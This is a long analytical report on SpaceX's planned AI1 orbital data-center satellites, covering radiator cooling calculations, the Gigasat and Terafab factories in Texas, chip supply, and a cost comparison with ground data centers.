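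TechSpot considered ammonia a more likely coolant than water, and the time the satellite spends in the Earth's shadow is a good reason to agree. If the chips paused there to save the battery, radiators weighing 400 kilograms would cool from 56 °C to the freezing point of water in about five minutes. By the end of a 21-minute eclipse they would be near −60 °C, where ammonia is still liquid. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* proposes a water loop and relies on continuous sunlight to keep it from freezing, but AI1's orbit has about three months of eclipses a year.

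Ammonia can still freeze in orbit. Its freezing point is about −78 °C, and *Thermal/Vacuum Testing of an International Space Station Active Thermal Control System* (1996) describes surroundings as cold as −103 °C, which stay below that point for 30 minutes of every orbit. The station's radiators therefore have tubes that can survive freezing. The station's pumps can also send warm ammonia around the radiators instead of through them, and AI1 could do the same.

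Ammonia's drawback is the pressure it needs at AI1's temperatures. To stay liquid at 65 °C, it needs about 29 times atmospheric pressure, while the station's loops normally run at about 20. SpaceX could also use water for the equipment inside and ammonia for the radiators outside, as the station does, but that would add a heat exchanger and another temperature drop.

### How hot the radiators must be

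The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

*P* = *εσAT*⁴

Here *A* is the area and *T* the temperature in kelvins, which count from absolute zero (0 °C is 273 K). The constant *σ* is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity *ε* is the fraction of a perfect radiator's output that the surface emits at the same temperature, and 0.9 is typical of a good white coating. Because the temperature is raised to the fourth power, a surface at 400 K radiates 71 percent more heat than one at 350 K.

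The 110 square meters could mean two things. If it is the total radiating surface, shedding 150 kilowatts takes

*T* = (150,000 ÷ (0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 110))^¼ ≈ 404 K, or 131 °C

If 110 square meters is the area of the panels and both sides radiate, the radiating surface doubles to 220 square meters and the temperature drops to 340 K, or 67 °C.

In the transcript of the June video, *Elon Musk's Full SpaceX Update From Today* (2026), SpaceX assumes double-sided radiators that shed about 1,400 watts per square meter. Over 110 square meters, that is 154 kilowatts, almost exactly the peak load. The 110 square meters must therefore be panel area, and each face has to shed about 700 watts per square meter. The other reading would also require liquid at 131 °C, which is far too hot for the chips.

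The calculation so far leaves out the heat the radiators absorb. The Earth gives off about 240 watts of infrared light per square meter, and an upright panel at 600 kilometers would absorb about 54 watts per square meter of it on each face. Direct sunlight adds nothing if the panels are exactly edge-on to the Sun. If they are tilted 5 degrees off, white paint that absorbs a fifth of the sunlight would take in another 24 watts per square meter on one face.

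*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* uses harsher assumptions, under which the radiator absorbs 150 watts per square meter and loses 15 percent of its output because other parts of the spacecraft block its view of space. The table gives the surface temperature AI1 would need in each case. The middle row adds 12 kilowatts for the lasers and other equipment, in case their heat also goes through the radiators.

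| Heat to remove | No absorbed heat | Heat from the Earth only | Harsher assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kW (average) | 48 °C | 56 °C | 83 °C |
| 132 kW (average plus other equipment) | 56 °C | 63 °C | 89 °C |
| 150 kW (peak) | 67 °C | 73 °C | 99 °C |

AI1's radiators should do better than the figures in the last column because they are edge-on to the Sun. They will probably do somewhat worse than those in the middle column because the warm solar wings also radiate heat toward them.

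### What the chips accept

Coolant for a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips, the generation before the GB300, must enter at 45 °C or below and return at 65 °C or below, according to the server maker QCT (2025). Rubin has the same entry limit. If AI1's coolant were at both limits, it would average about 55 °C in the radiators, and the radiator surface would be a little cooler.

At 55 °C, 220 square meters of surface can shed 118 kilowatts after absorbing the Earth's heat. That is almost exactly AI1's average load, so the radiators appear just able to handle the average but not the peak. To shed the peak of 150 kilowatts at the same temperature, SpaceX would need about 140 square meters of panel instead of 110. A radiator can shed the 1,400 watts per square meter that SpaceX called "very achievable", but its surface would have to be around 75 °C.

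Short peaks are not a problem. If the radiators, coolant and cold plates together weigh 500 kilograms, 30 kilowatts of excess heat would warm them by only about 4 °C a minute, so software could slow the chips before they overheated. *AI Infrastructure in Space* suggests scheduling work around expected temperatures, which would let a satellite cool down before a demanding job.

SpaceX could also let the chips run hotter. Today's chips slow down at around 83 to 85 °C, according to Forethought, which puts the practical limit for the coolant at perhaps 40 to 60 °C. Musk presented a chip for space called D3 at the Terafab event in March. Its designers want it to run hotter so that the radiators can be lighter, according to steve.blog's *TERAFAB Launch on the Moon* (2026). Raising a radiator's temperature from 55 to 80 °C would let it radiate about a third more heat. But chips waste more power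 and wear out faster when they run hotter, and nobody could replace them on AI1. The first satellites will use Nvidia chips instead of D3, and the satellites will have more heat to remove after the autumn redesign.

### Why the space station needs so much more radiator

The space station is the best comparison because its cooling system has worked for years with pumped liquid and large unfolding radiators. The main system can remove 70 kilowatts of heat, half through each of two ammonia loops. Tom's Hardware gives the radiators an area of 422 square meters, or 166 watts per square meter. AI1 would have to remove twice as much heat with about a quarter of the area, which is roughly eight times as much heat per square meter.

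*To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026) puts the area of the station's radiators at 325 square meters, while the outer dimensions in NASA's overview come to 475. Based on these figures, AI1's radiators would have to perform six to nine times as well as the station's.

Temperature accounts for most of the gap. The station has to keep people comfortable and dry its cabin air, so one of its water loops runs at 4 °C, and the ammonia that cools it is at about 3 °C. NASA aims for −40 °C where the ammonia leaves the radiators. If their surface averages −20 °C, it emits less than a third as much as a surface at 67 °C. Absorbed heat also offsets a larger share of a cold radiator's output. The same 54 watts from the Earth cancels a quarter of what a surface emits at −20 °C, but only 7 percent at 73 °C.

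By this estimate, the station's panels should still radiate about 310 watts per square meter, nearly twice their rating. The remaining difference is probably due to design. The station's modules and solar wings block part of the panels' view of space, and NASA had to guarantee 70 kilowatts in bad conditions and with aging paint because the crew's lives depend on it. SpaceX can accept more risk on an uncrewed satellite. The comparison with the station therefore doesn't show that AI1's radiators are too small, but their performance remains unproven.

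### Weight is the bigger problem

The station's six main radiators weigh 1,123 kilograms each, or 6.7 tonnes in total, excluding pumps and ammonia tanks. They shed about 10 watts of heat per kilogram. Engineers designed them in the 1990s and had little reason to make them lighter. The table shows what AI1's radiators would weigh at that ratio and at several higher ones.

| Radiator | Watts per kilogram | Mass for 150 kW | Evidence |
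|---|---|---|---|
| Space station | 10 | 14 tonnes | In orbit |
| NASA carbon-composite panels | About 90 | 1.7 tonnes | Ground tests |
| *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling* | 100 | 1.5 tonnes | Calculation |
| Forethought | 170 to 360 | 0.4 to 0.9 tonnes | Calculation |
| *Tether-Based Architecture* | 400 | 0.4 tonnes | Preliminary design |

AI1 should weigh about 2.1 tonnes in total, so radiators like the carbon panels would leave only 400 kilograms for everything else. To meet its target of 70 kilowatts per ton, SpaceX needs radiators close to those in the last two rows of the table. The rough mass budget for the June design allowed 260 to 400 kilograms for radiators. This is lighter than most of Forethought's range because AI1's panels would run hotter than the 20 to 40 °C that Forethought assumes.

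Forethought concludes that cooling is "unlikely to be a major bottleneck" and could cost less than on Earth, but it notes that nobody has flown radiators like these. In its worst case, radiators take up 60 percent of a satellite's mass. Heavy radiators would make each AI1 satellite more expensive to launch but would not stop it from working. How much the extra expense matters depends on Starship.

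### "Literally impossible"

Physics allows a data center to be cooled in orbit. The International Space Station already sheds half a server rack's worth of heat, and the Stefan-Boltzmann law implies that AI1 needs a radiator less than a fifth the size of its solar array. Many critics of orbital data centers nonetheless start with cooling. The blog post *AI space datacenters are literally impossible* (Ulveon, 2025) calls the obstacle "a physics and thermodynamics problem, not an engineering challenge" and predicts that such data centers won't exist even in a hundred years.

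Musk exaggerates in the other direction. He said in the June video that cooling is "actually much easier in space than it is on Earth" because a satellite can radiate heat to the vacuum, and SpaceX advertises "Superior Cooling" on its website. AI1 needs no chillers, cooling towers or water supply, but a cooling tower can get rid of much more heat from the same area, and technicians can repair it. Nishball and colleagues, who think orbital data centers could eventually compete, write that cooling is "decisively not 'free'" and call it the largest structural constraint on computing in orbit.

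In March Musk gave SpaceNews a better argument, that it was "safe to say SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in space" because the company operates more than 10,000 Starlink satellites. A commenter on the Tom's Hardware article replied that a Starlink satellite has only 1 to 3 kilowatts of solar power. Recent ones produce far more, an estimated 28 to 50 kilowatts.

The reader still had a point, because even V3 handles only about a third of AI1's power. V3's heat is also easier to remove, because some of the power leaves as radio waves and large antennas can radiate part of their heat directly from their surfaces. AI1's heat comes from one dense rack and has to travel through pipes to panels many meters away. Starlink's record is good evidence that SpaceX can build reliable thermal systems in large numbers, but it is little evidence of how a 150-kilowatt liquid loop would perform.

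### Pumps, hoses and punctures

A pump failure would leave very little time to react. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* considers a 25-kilogram computer module that draws 5 kilowatts and loses its cooling:

5,000 watts ÷ (25 kilograms × 500 joules per kilogram per °C) = 0.4 °C per second

A margin of 25 °C would last about a minute. AI1's computer would heat up at nearly the same rate if it weighed 630 kilograms and drew 120 kilowatts. A 100-kilogram computer, the lightest in the mass budget, would use up the margin in about 10 seconds. The satellite would have to switch pumps or cut the power automatically, because an operator on the ground would be too slow.

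One of the International Space Station's two main ammonia pumps stopped on July 31, 2010, halving the station's cooling for more than two weeks. Astronauts needed three spacewalks to replace it. AI1's redundant loops should protect it from a single failure, but SpaceX has not said how much heat one loop can remove alone. If each loop has its own radiators, losing one would roughly halve the computing the satellite can sustain. If both loops run through every panel, as in the station's smaller radiators for its power equipment, the remaining loop could still use the whole radiator surface.

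Leaks are harder to design around. Tech Briefs calls them a significant concern for the station, whose ammonia flows through long external pipes and thin panels. In December 2022, a Soyuz spacecraft docked at the station lost its coolant through a hole less than a millimeter wide. The Russian space agency blamed a micrometeoroid and sent up an uncrewed replacement to bring the crew home.

Forethought, however, counts no confirmed Starlink failure from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years. That record is more encouraging for satellites in general than for AI1's radiator, because a small hole disables a pressurized tube but not a solar panel. AI1 would also have 220 square meters of exposed radiator surface. The station's valves can shut off a damaged radiator, and its tanks hold about 290 kilograms of spare ammonia per loop. AI1 could have similar valves, but it could carry only a small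 fraction of that much spare ammonia.

The radiators also have to unfold without leaking. Dahl compared their size to that of the solar arrays on Starlink V3, which SpaceX has experience with, though Forethought estimates that those arrays are more than twice as large. Solar arrays need only flexible wires at their folds, while a liquid radiator needs flexible hoses or rotating joints that hold pressure after the shaking of launch and through years of heating and cooling. The station has both, so the technology works. But if each AI1 had ten hoses, launching one gigawatt of satellites per year would mean launching about 67,000 to 83,000 hoses, and a loose one could not be tightened in orbit.

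*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes removing the pumps. It spreads the chips across the back of the solar array, so each panel radiates its own chips' heat. All the sunlight a panel absorbs then becomes heat in that panel, about 1,225 watts per square meter if it absorbs 90 percent. Ignoring heat from the Earth, two good radiating faces can shed this at about 58 °C, so the idea is physically reasonable. A failure would affect one panel instead of the whole satellite. But spreading AI1's 72 GPUs over 600 square meters would break up the rack's fast internal network, so SpaceX would have to give up the standard Nvidia system that makes AI1 comparatively quick to develop.

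## The Gigasat and Terafab factories

SpaceX plans to build AI1 satellites at Gigasat, a factory complex in Bastrop County, just east of Austin, Texas. Musk wants production to reach one gigawatt per year by the end of 2027. At that rate, SpaceX would have to finish a satellite every 63 to 79 minutes, day and night. Most of the parts are ordinary enough that a large factory could make them in these numbers within a few years, but AI chips are much harder to make. SpaceX wants to produce its own chips at a second site, Terafab, which was only starting construction in December 2026.

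### What already stood in Bastrop

SpaceX had more than 1,500 employees in Bastrop before it announced Gigasat, according to Community Impact's *Bastrop* (2026). They mainly make Starlink terminals, the dishes that customers put on their roofs. Starlink gained 1.7 million subscribers in the second quarter of 2026, which required roughly 19,000 terminals a day. The site therefore has experience mass-producing electronics but not building whole satellites, which SpaceX has done in Redmond, Washington.

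SpaceX also packages chips in Bastrop, connecting finished chips to each other and to a circuit board. *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund Grant To SpaceX* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2025) describes a $17.3 million grant for an expansion in which SpaceX was investing more than $280 million. The finished plant would be the largest of its kind in North America, according to Expansion Solutions.

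Gigasat would add the rest of the production chain. In one building, workers would melt purified silicon, draw it into large crystals called ingots and saw these into thin wafers. A factory next door would turn the wafers into solar cells. The Real Deal's *Musk's SpaceX eyes 11M sf "Gigasat" factory in Bastrop County* (2026) places both buildings and the satellite factory on FM 1209, the road where SpaceX already had its solar plant. At 11 million square feet, or about a million square meters, the complex would be slightly larger than Tesla's car factory near Austin. Some of that space is for Starlink terminals and ground stations, as Tom's Hardware reported, so only part of it is available for AI1.

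In June SpaceX was building the solar factory but had not broken ground on the satellite factory. Musk expected both to work "at some reasonable volume" by the end of 2027. Tesla, Musk's car company, took about a year from the start of construction to the first deliveries in Shanghai, and about 21 months in Austin. At a similar pace, if SpaceX started in the summer of 2026, the satellite factory would open between mid-2027 and the spring of 2028, and would then need time to reach full production.

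The public record on the site's cost and permits mostly concerns the older Starlink plant. On May 26, county commissioners nominated an $855 million expansion of that plant for a state program that refunds sales tax, according to the Elgin Courier's *SpaceX closer to $855M Starlink expansion*. Spread over Gigasat's 11 million square feet, $855 million would be $78 per square foot, less than many plain warehouses cost, so it can pay for only part of Gigasat at most. The refund is worth $7,500 per employee, up to a total of $3.75 million for 500 employees. That is less than half a percent of the investment, so it can hardly have influenced SpaceX's decision.

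*Тут собирают спутники Starlink* (Jin, 2026) reported in August that SpaceX would refit interior spaces at the Bastrop plant from September 2026 to the autumn of 2027. If AI1 production depends on those rooms, SpaceX would have only a few months after the refit to reach the required production rate before Musk's deadline.

### What one gigawatt per year takes

The table shows what the factory would have to produce for the June design, counting satellites first by peak power and then by average power.

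| Needed for one gigawatt per year | At 150 kW per satellite | At 120 kW per satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites per day | 18 | 23 |
| Solar array per year, at 600 m² per satellite | 4.0 million m² | 5.0 million m² |
| Solar array per year, at 800 m² per satellite | 5.3 million m² | 6.7 million m² |
| Radiator panel per year | 730,000 m² | 920,000 m² |
| GPUs per year | 480,000 | 600,000 |

The row with 800 square meters is for the larger array that would make up for five years of wear on the cells.

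SpaceX launched between eight and nine Starlink satellites a day in 2025, less than half the number Gigasat would have to produce. Starlink V3 is the closest to AI1 in size, but SpaceX had not yet built it in such numbers. Musk said on the company's August earnings call that he expected to have about 1,000 V3 satellites in orbit around the second quarter of 2027. That works out to three to five satellites a day from September 2026, although the pace also depends on how often Starship flies.

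Building 18 to 23 satellites a day is fast for spacecraft but slow for a factory. A large car plant finishes a car about every minute, and Airbus delivers around two airliners a day. Other industries already manufacture at the target rate, but doing so with a machine that must work for years without repair would be new.

### Solar cells

Four million square meters is 4 square kilometers, somewhat larger than Central Park in New York. With wafers of a common size, 18 centimeters on a side, that is about 120 million cells a year, or nearly four every second.

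The solar industry rates its cells under standard sunlight of 1,000 watts per square meter. Sunlight in orbit is 36 percent stronger, which nearly makes up for the array's losses. One gigawatt in orbit therefore takes about one gigawatt of rated cells, or up to 1.7 gigawatts with the larger arrays.

At the end of 2025, US factories could make roughly 3 gigawatts of silicon cells a year. SpaceX would need between a third and a little more than half of that capacity, which explains why it wants its own factory. One gigawatt is a modest amount for the industry worldwide, which makes around 700 gigawatts a year, mostly in China, where many single factories make several gigawatts.

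China makes almost all of the world's solar wafers, so a company that buys them is exposed to tariffs and export controls. Making ingots and wafers in Texas removes that risk, and would also let SpaceX make thinner cells, which weigh less. But many Western companies in this business have gone bankrupt, and SpaceX could instead buy the cells, which cost little compared with the chips.

At 100 gigawatts per year, SpaceX would need more than 30 times the 2025 US capacity and about a seventh of world production. The technology would be the same, but a factory on that scale would need far more space than one corner of a site in Bastrop.

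### Likely delays on the production line

Making cells, circuit boards, wiring and satellite bodies is ordinary manufacturing and would not require SpaceX to invent anything. Other companies make similar products in much larger numbers, and SpaceX can buy most of the machines. Late equipment or poor early quality may still delay production by months.

The unfolding radiators could delay production because no factory has ever made liquid-filled ones in quantity. Laser links could also cause delays. Current Starlink satellites carry only a few 100-gigabit lasers each, while an AI1 satellite would need ten of them to reach a terabit, or at least 67,000 lasers a year in total. SpaceX could use fewer if it develops faster lasers.

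Testing could also take up much of the factory. If SpaceX ran each computer for three weeks before launch to weed out early failures, the computers on test would draw

1,000 megawatts × 21 ÷ 365 ≈ 58 megawatts

That is about 380 to 480 computers running on the ground at any time. SpaceX would need a medium-sized data center in Bastrop, with its own power and cooling, to test the computers it sends to orbit. It could easily build one, since it builds much larger data centers for xAI, but the testing adds to the cost, and rushing it would send more faulty chips to orbit.

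Starlink V3 also uses all of these parts in some form. Musk said in August that SpaceX would launch about ten times as many V3 satellites as it had V2, so AI1 and V3 would compete for cells and lasers unless Gigasat can supply both.

### Why SpaceX wants its own chips

SpaceX had already warned in its prospectus that it needed far more chips than it could get. On the August call, Musk said memory was the industry's current limit, with output growing by about 20 percent a year while demand grew by 200 percent (SpaceX, 2026). After two years at those rates, supply would be 1.4 times as large and demand nine times as large. Demand can't outgrow supply by that much for long, because rising prices would drive some buyers away, but Musk expects those high prices and SpaceX would have to pay them.

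SpaceX can probably buy enough GPUs for the first gigawatt of satellites, though. Musk also said on the call that the company would receive "a very significant percent" of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027. Building one gigawatt of satellites per year would take 480,000 to 600,000 GPUs, about as many as the 555,000 SpaceX has at Colossus II, according to Tom's Hardware.

The satellites would have to compete with SpaceX's own ground sites for these GPUs. Bret Johnsen, the finance chief, said on the call that new computing equipment was paying for itself in less than a year. As long as that is true, every month a GPU spends in a satellite factory or waiting for a rocket costs SpaceX a lot of income. A chip shortage therefore gives the company a reason to fill its ground data centers first.

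SpaceX needs Terafab for its later plans because it could not buy enough chips to launch 100 gigawatts a year. Musk wants Terafab to make one terawatt of chips a year, ten times that amount. It would make both memory and logic chips, which do the calculations, and package them together. The industry normally spreads these steps over several companies and countries. Tesla would use some of the chips in cars and robots.

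### From Austin to Grimes County

When Musk announced Terafab in March, he wanted to start with an "advanced technology fab" in Austin (Fortune, 2026). This fab, or chip factory, would have the equipment to make and test any kind of chip, and Tesla and SpaceX would run it together. The Real Deal described Terafab as a project of more than $20 billion.

By May SpaceX had a much larger plan and another location, around Gibbons Creek Reservoir in Grimes County, northwest of Houston. Grimes County's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2026) estimates the cost at $55 billion for the initial phases and $119 billion if SpaceX builds the later ones. The notice names SpaceX alone as the owner. The reservoir once cooled a coal power station, and plentiful water is useful for a chip plant, which has to rinse its wafers many times.

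Grimes County has about 34,000 people. On June 3, after hours of mostly negative comments from residents, its commissioners approved a 35-year tax agreement, according to KEDT's *Grimes County leaders approve tax break for planned SpaceX chip facility* (2026). *SpaceX wins a Texas county tax break* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that SpaceX will pay no county property tax on the plant and will give the county a $10 million lump sum. County Judge Joe Fauth, who leads the commissioners, also spoke of a guaranteed "$20 million for a 35-year period", which could mean $20 million in total or every year. For comparison, a 0.1 percent property tax on $55 billion would bring in $55 million a year. Without the deal, however, SpaceX might have built elsewhere, leaving the county with nothing.

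The residents had better grounds to complain about the process. The county had not posted any of the agreements on its website when the commissioners voted, according to WTAW's *Grimes County Commissioners Approve Three SpaceX Agreements* (2026). David Tullos, the only commissioner to vote no, told ABC13 that he did not think there had been "an honest negotiation" (*Grimes County grants tax break to SpaceX for proposed facility*).

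The state announced its support for the project on August 6. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026) puts the first phase at more than $16.8 billion and 3,000 jobs, and the state grant at $30 million. The project also qualifies for a program that lowers school property taxes for large industrial plants. The finished site would have 100 million square feet of floor space, nine times as much as Gigasat.

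The county's $55 billion figure covered several phases, so the $16.8 billion is not necessarily a cut. It is still a small start for a project with these goals. The Taiwanese company TSMC, the leading manufacturer of advanced chips, budgeted $65 billion for its first three fabs in Arizona, or about $22 billion each. The budget for Terafab's first phase would pay for less than one such fab.

SpaceX can afford the first phase, which costs less than the $18.4 billion it spent on equipment and buildings in the second quarter. The full cost of $119 billion is more than the $100 billion it had in cash and securities at the end of June. When an analyst asked on the August call about the money needed for projects like Terafab, Johnsen talked about the quick returns on AI computing and gave no figure for the fab.

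State records listed a 2026 construction start for the first phase, according to Manufacturing Dive. SpaceX just about kept to that schedule. *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (Graves, 2026) reported on December 3 that SpaceX had filed permits and that the construction window had opened.

### Whether a newcomer can make advanced chips

Neither SpaceX nor Tesla has ever manufactured a chip from a bare wafer. Tom's Hardware reported that they plan to begin with the 2-nanometer generation, the most advanced in production. ("2-nanometer" is a label, and no part of the chip is that small.) Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI Chip Project to Kick Off in Texas* (2026) noted that Musk has no background in the chip industry and "a history of over-promising".

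An advanced wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months, and a mistake in almost any of them can ruin it. Chipmakers measure their success by yield, the share of chips that work. Intel has made chips since 1968, and in early 2026 its newest process, 18A, had a yield of about 65 percent, according to an analyst quoted by LaPedus (2026), in *Intel Joins Elon Musk’s Fab Project*. That process mainly makes laptop processors. Large chips do worse because each has more area in which a defect can land. If 65 percent of chips measuring one square centimeter have no defects, the share for a chip eight times as large, about the size of the biggest AI processors, is

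0.65⁸ ≈ 3 percent

Designers can salvage many of the defective chips by switching off the damaged parts, or they can build a processor from several smaller chips. The calculation still shows how much better than "mostly working" a process must be to make AI chips cheaply.

Even experienced companies need years to open a new plant. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024. Samsung postponed its fab in Taylor, Texas, by about two years. The company had about $40 billion invested in the state by 2025, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund Grant To Samsung Austin Semiconductor* (2025). Equipment is also scarce. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and it sells only around 50 a year. Burke (2026), in *Can Intel Foundry's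 Advanced Packaging Bring the Terafab Vision to the Stars?*, counts equipment and memory among the limits on Terafab's growth.

SpaceX's main answer is Intel, which joined the project in April. The Next Web (2026) reported that Intel will contribute its 18A process, which it already uses in Arizona and Oregon. Terafab therefore doesn't have to develop a process from scratch. It is less clear who would run the process. Burke treats the deal as a contract for Intel to make chips, while *Terafab Partnership* (techsoda, 2026) describes Intel as licensing its technology. A license would leave SpaceX to learn the hardest part, getting a good yield, largely by itself.

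Intel is also less help with memory, which Musk considers the scarcest part. AI processors use stacks of DRAM, a type of memory that Intel stopped making in 1985. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of these stacks, and none of them has joined Terafab.

The companies also argue that they learn quickly. With logic, memory and packaging in one place, engineers could change a design, make it and test it without shipping wafers around the world, and the research fab in Austin would let them experiment before the large plant opens. SpaceX developed its rockets similarly, by building and testing many versions, and its packaging work in Bastrop gives it some relevant experience. But a rocket engine can fail and be back on the test stand within days, whereas designers of a chip that takes three months to make have only about four chances a year to learn from a complete run. Small priority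 batches can shorten the wait, though not to days.

The best precedent is Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometer chips with technology from IBM. It broke ground in September 2023 and had working test transistors by July 2025, which is encouraging for newcomers. It planned mass production for 2027, about four years after construction began. If Terafab started construction in December 2026 and kept the same pace, it would have test transistors in late 2028 and start mass production around the end of 2030, a year after Musk's target date for launching 100 gigawatts annually. Even then, one new fab would fall far short of doubling the world's supply.

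SpaceX's August decision to build only on Nvidia's chips fits this timing, although it came two days before the governor announced Terafab. AI1 would depend on Nvidia for its first years in orbit, and Nvidia depends on TSMC to make its processors.

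## Summer 2026: what computing in orbit would cost

Nvidia's chips would probably also be the largest single cost of an AI1 satellite. In June, Tech Times pointed out that SpaceX had not answered whether computing in orbit is cheaper than in "a warehouse in Texas". Between May and August, analysts, bankers and researchers published estimates ranging from orbit costing more than four times as much as the ground to orbit becoming cheaper by 2032. A few assumptions explain most of the disagreement, and a simple model shows which ones.

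### One rack in orbit and on the ground

The model divides what a satellite costs by the computing it delivers:

cost per kilowatt-year = (chips + satellite + launch) ÷ (power × lifetime × share in use)

A kilowatt-year is one kilowatt of chips working for a year. The share of chips in use falls when chips break, when the satellite pauses computing in the Earth's shadow and when customers have no work for it. For a data center on the ground, the costs of the building, its power equipment and electricity replace those of the satellite and launch.

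Nvidia does not publish a price for a GB300 rack. Nishball and colleagues estimate that 16 GPUs of the same generation cost $0.98 million with servers, networking and storage, so the 72 in a rack would cost about $4.4 million. At the chip price Forethought assumes, a 140-kilowatt rack would cost $3.6 million.

The best available figure for the rest of the satellite comes from Edison Yu and his fellow analysts at Deutsche Bank, who modeled SpaceX's plan in July. They expect AI1's hardware without the chips to cost about $13,000 per kilowatt in 2029, according to 龙 in *5年内逼近，10年内超越地面数据中心！这家投行搭了太空数据中心的成本模型*. That is $2.0 million for 150 kilowatts. Launching the satellite, which has an estimated mass of 2.1 tonnes, would cost $0.4 million at $200 per kilogram and $3.2 million at $1,500, roughly today's price.

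For computing on the ground, Nishball and colleagues budget $382,000 for a building and power equipment that can supply 30.5 kilowatts, or $12,500 per kilowatt. The building lasts 15 years, so a third of its cost should be charged to a rack that runs for five. They assume that electricity costs 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour and that cooling and other losses add 35 percent to the chips' consumption.

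The comparison below assumes an average of 120 kilowatts for five years, both in orbit and on the ground. In orbit, 77 percent of the computing capacity is in use, because an average of 80 percent of the chips still work (with 9 percent failing each year) and the satellite is in sunlight 96 percent of the time. On the ground, 95 percent is in use because technicians replace broken parts.

| Millions of dollars | Orbit, $200 per kg | Orbit, $1,500 per kg | Ground |
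|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Satellite, or building and power equipment | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Launch | 0.4 | 3.2 | – |
| Electricity | – | – | 0.6 |
| Total | 6.8 | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| Kilowatt-years delivered | 460 | 460 | 570 |
| Dollars per kilowatt-year | 14,800 | 20,900 | 9,800 |

So AI1 would cost about 50 percent more than the ground with a cheap launch, and about twice as much with today's launch prices.

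Chips are the largest item in every column. Electricity makes up only 11 percent of the cost on the ground, which limits the saving from free sunlight. The satellite also needs staff and ground stations, which Nishball and colleagues expect to cost $0.15 per GPU per hour by the mid-2030s, or almost $0.5 million for AI1 over five years. The table leaves out this cost, which would cancel most of the saving on electricity.

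### What would have to change

The next table starts from the satellite with a $200 launch and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Dollars per kilowatt-year |
|---|---|
| None | 14,800 |
| The launch is free | 13,900 |
| The satellite is in sunlight all the time | 14,200 |
| The satellite costs half as much | 12,600 |
| No chips fail | 11,800 |
| 15 percent of the chips fail each year | 17,400 |
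| The satellite lasts three years | 22,600 |
| The satellite costs $50,000 per kilowatt, as current designs do | 26,700 |
| Customers use half the capacity | 29,600 |

None of these improvements is enough to match the $9,800 per kilowatt-year cost on the ground. A seven-year life would lower the orbital cost to about $11,500, but a rack on the ground could also run for longer. Losing chips or customers would raise the cost much more than losing a few months of sunlight to eclipses, which has little effect. A half-empty data center on the ground would also cost more, about $18,600 per kilowatt-year, but it could save on electricity.

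Chip failures are expensive because chips make up most of the investment. If 9 percent fail each year, the chips alone cost $9,600 per kilowatt-year in orbit, nearly as much as the total cost of computing on the ground. SpaceX could then spend only about $0.1 million building and launching each satellite before computing in orbit cost more than at a ground site.

Several inputs would have to improve together for computing in orbit to cost the same as on the ground. That would happen, for example, if a launch cost $100 per kilogram, the satellite cost $5,000 per kilowatt and only 2 percent of the chips failed each year. That satellite price is less than half of what Deutsche Bank expects in 2029. The failure rate is lower than on the ground, where Nishball and colleagues report that 3 to 6 percent of GPUs each year have faults that a person must fix.

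The result depends heavily on who pays for replacement chips. The model assumes that a manufacturer's warranty covers them on the ground, because Nishball and colleagues budget only $15,802 for servicing 16 GPUs. Forethought instead assumes that the operator buys them. If 9 percent of GPUs failed each year, the operator would buy 32 extra GPUs over five years for about $2 million, and computing on the ground would cost $13,300 per kilowatt-year. AI1 would then cost only 11 percent more. The true failure rate is uncertain, so better data on it could change the comparison more than another cut in launch prices.

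Ground costs are uncertain too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at a trade show in Taipei that a new one-gigawatt "AI factory" could cost close to $100 billion, with about half of that for computing. Van Berkel puts the cost at $35 billion to $60 billion. Huang's figures are much higher for both the chips and the building. Based on his figures, AI1 would cost about 16 percent more than a data center on the ground.

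### The price of a kilogram in orbit

Published launch prices are hard to compare. *The $200/kg Threshold* explains that the usual Falcon 9 price per kilogram is the advertised launch price divided by the rocket's maximum payload, which is not what a customer with a small satellite pays. Starship figures are projections, since nobody can yet buy a launch at $200 per kilogram.

SpaceX also doesn't have to pay the market price to launch its own satellites. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a launch could cost SpaceX $60 per kilogram if it used each part of Starship ten times, and $15 if it used each part a hundred times. At a profit margin of 75 percent, SpaceX would charge customers just under $250 per kilogram in the first case. SpaceX's own cost is the right number to use for AI1 if it has rockets to spare. If it has to turn away customers who would pay $250, launching its own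 satellites costs it that much in lost revenue.

Starship consists of a booster and an upper stage, and SpaceX wants to reuse both. Forethought and Deutsche Bank estimated what each degree of reuse would mean for the cost, which gives the following range for a 2.1-tonne AI1:

| Reuse of Starship | Source | Dollars per kg | Launch of one AI1, millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reuse of the upper stage, early flights | Deutsche Bank | 4,933 | 10.4 |
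| None | Forethought | 475 | 1.0 |
| Partial | Deutsche Bank | 398 | 0.8 |
| Booster flies 10 times, upper stage once | Forethought | 228 | 0.5 |
| Full | Deutsche Bank | 170 | 0.4 |
| Both stages fly 10 times | Forethought | 93 | 0.2 |
| Both stages fly 25 times | Forethought | 51 | 0.1 |

Estimates of the launch cost per kilogram differ more than tenfold for a Starship that SpaceX can't reuse. Forethought assumes a complete rocket costs $90 million to build and carries 200 tonnes. If Starship carries 100 tonnes, Deutsche Bank's figure works out to almost $500 million per flight, so the bank probably spreads large fixed costs over a few early flights. If the bank's figure is right, launching one of the first AI1 satellites could cost more than twice as much as the rack inside it.

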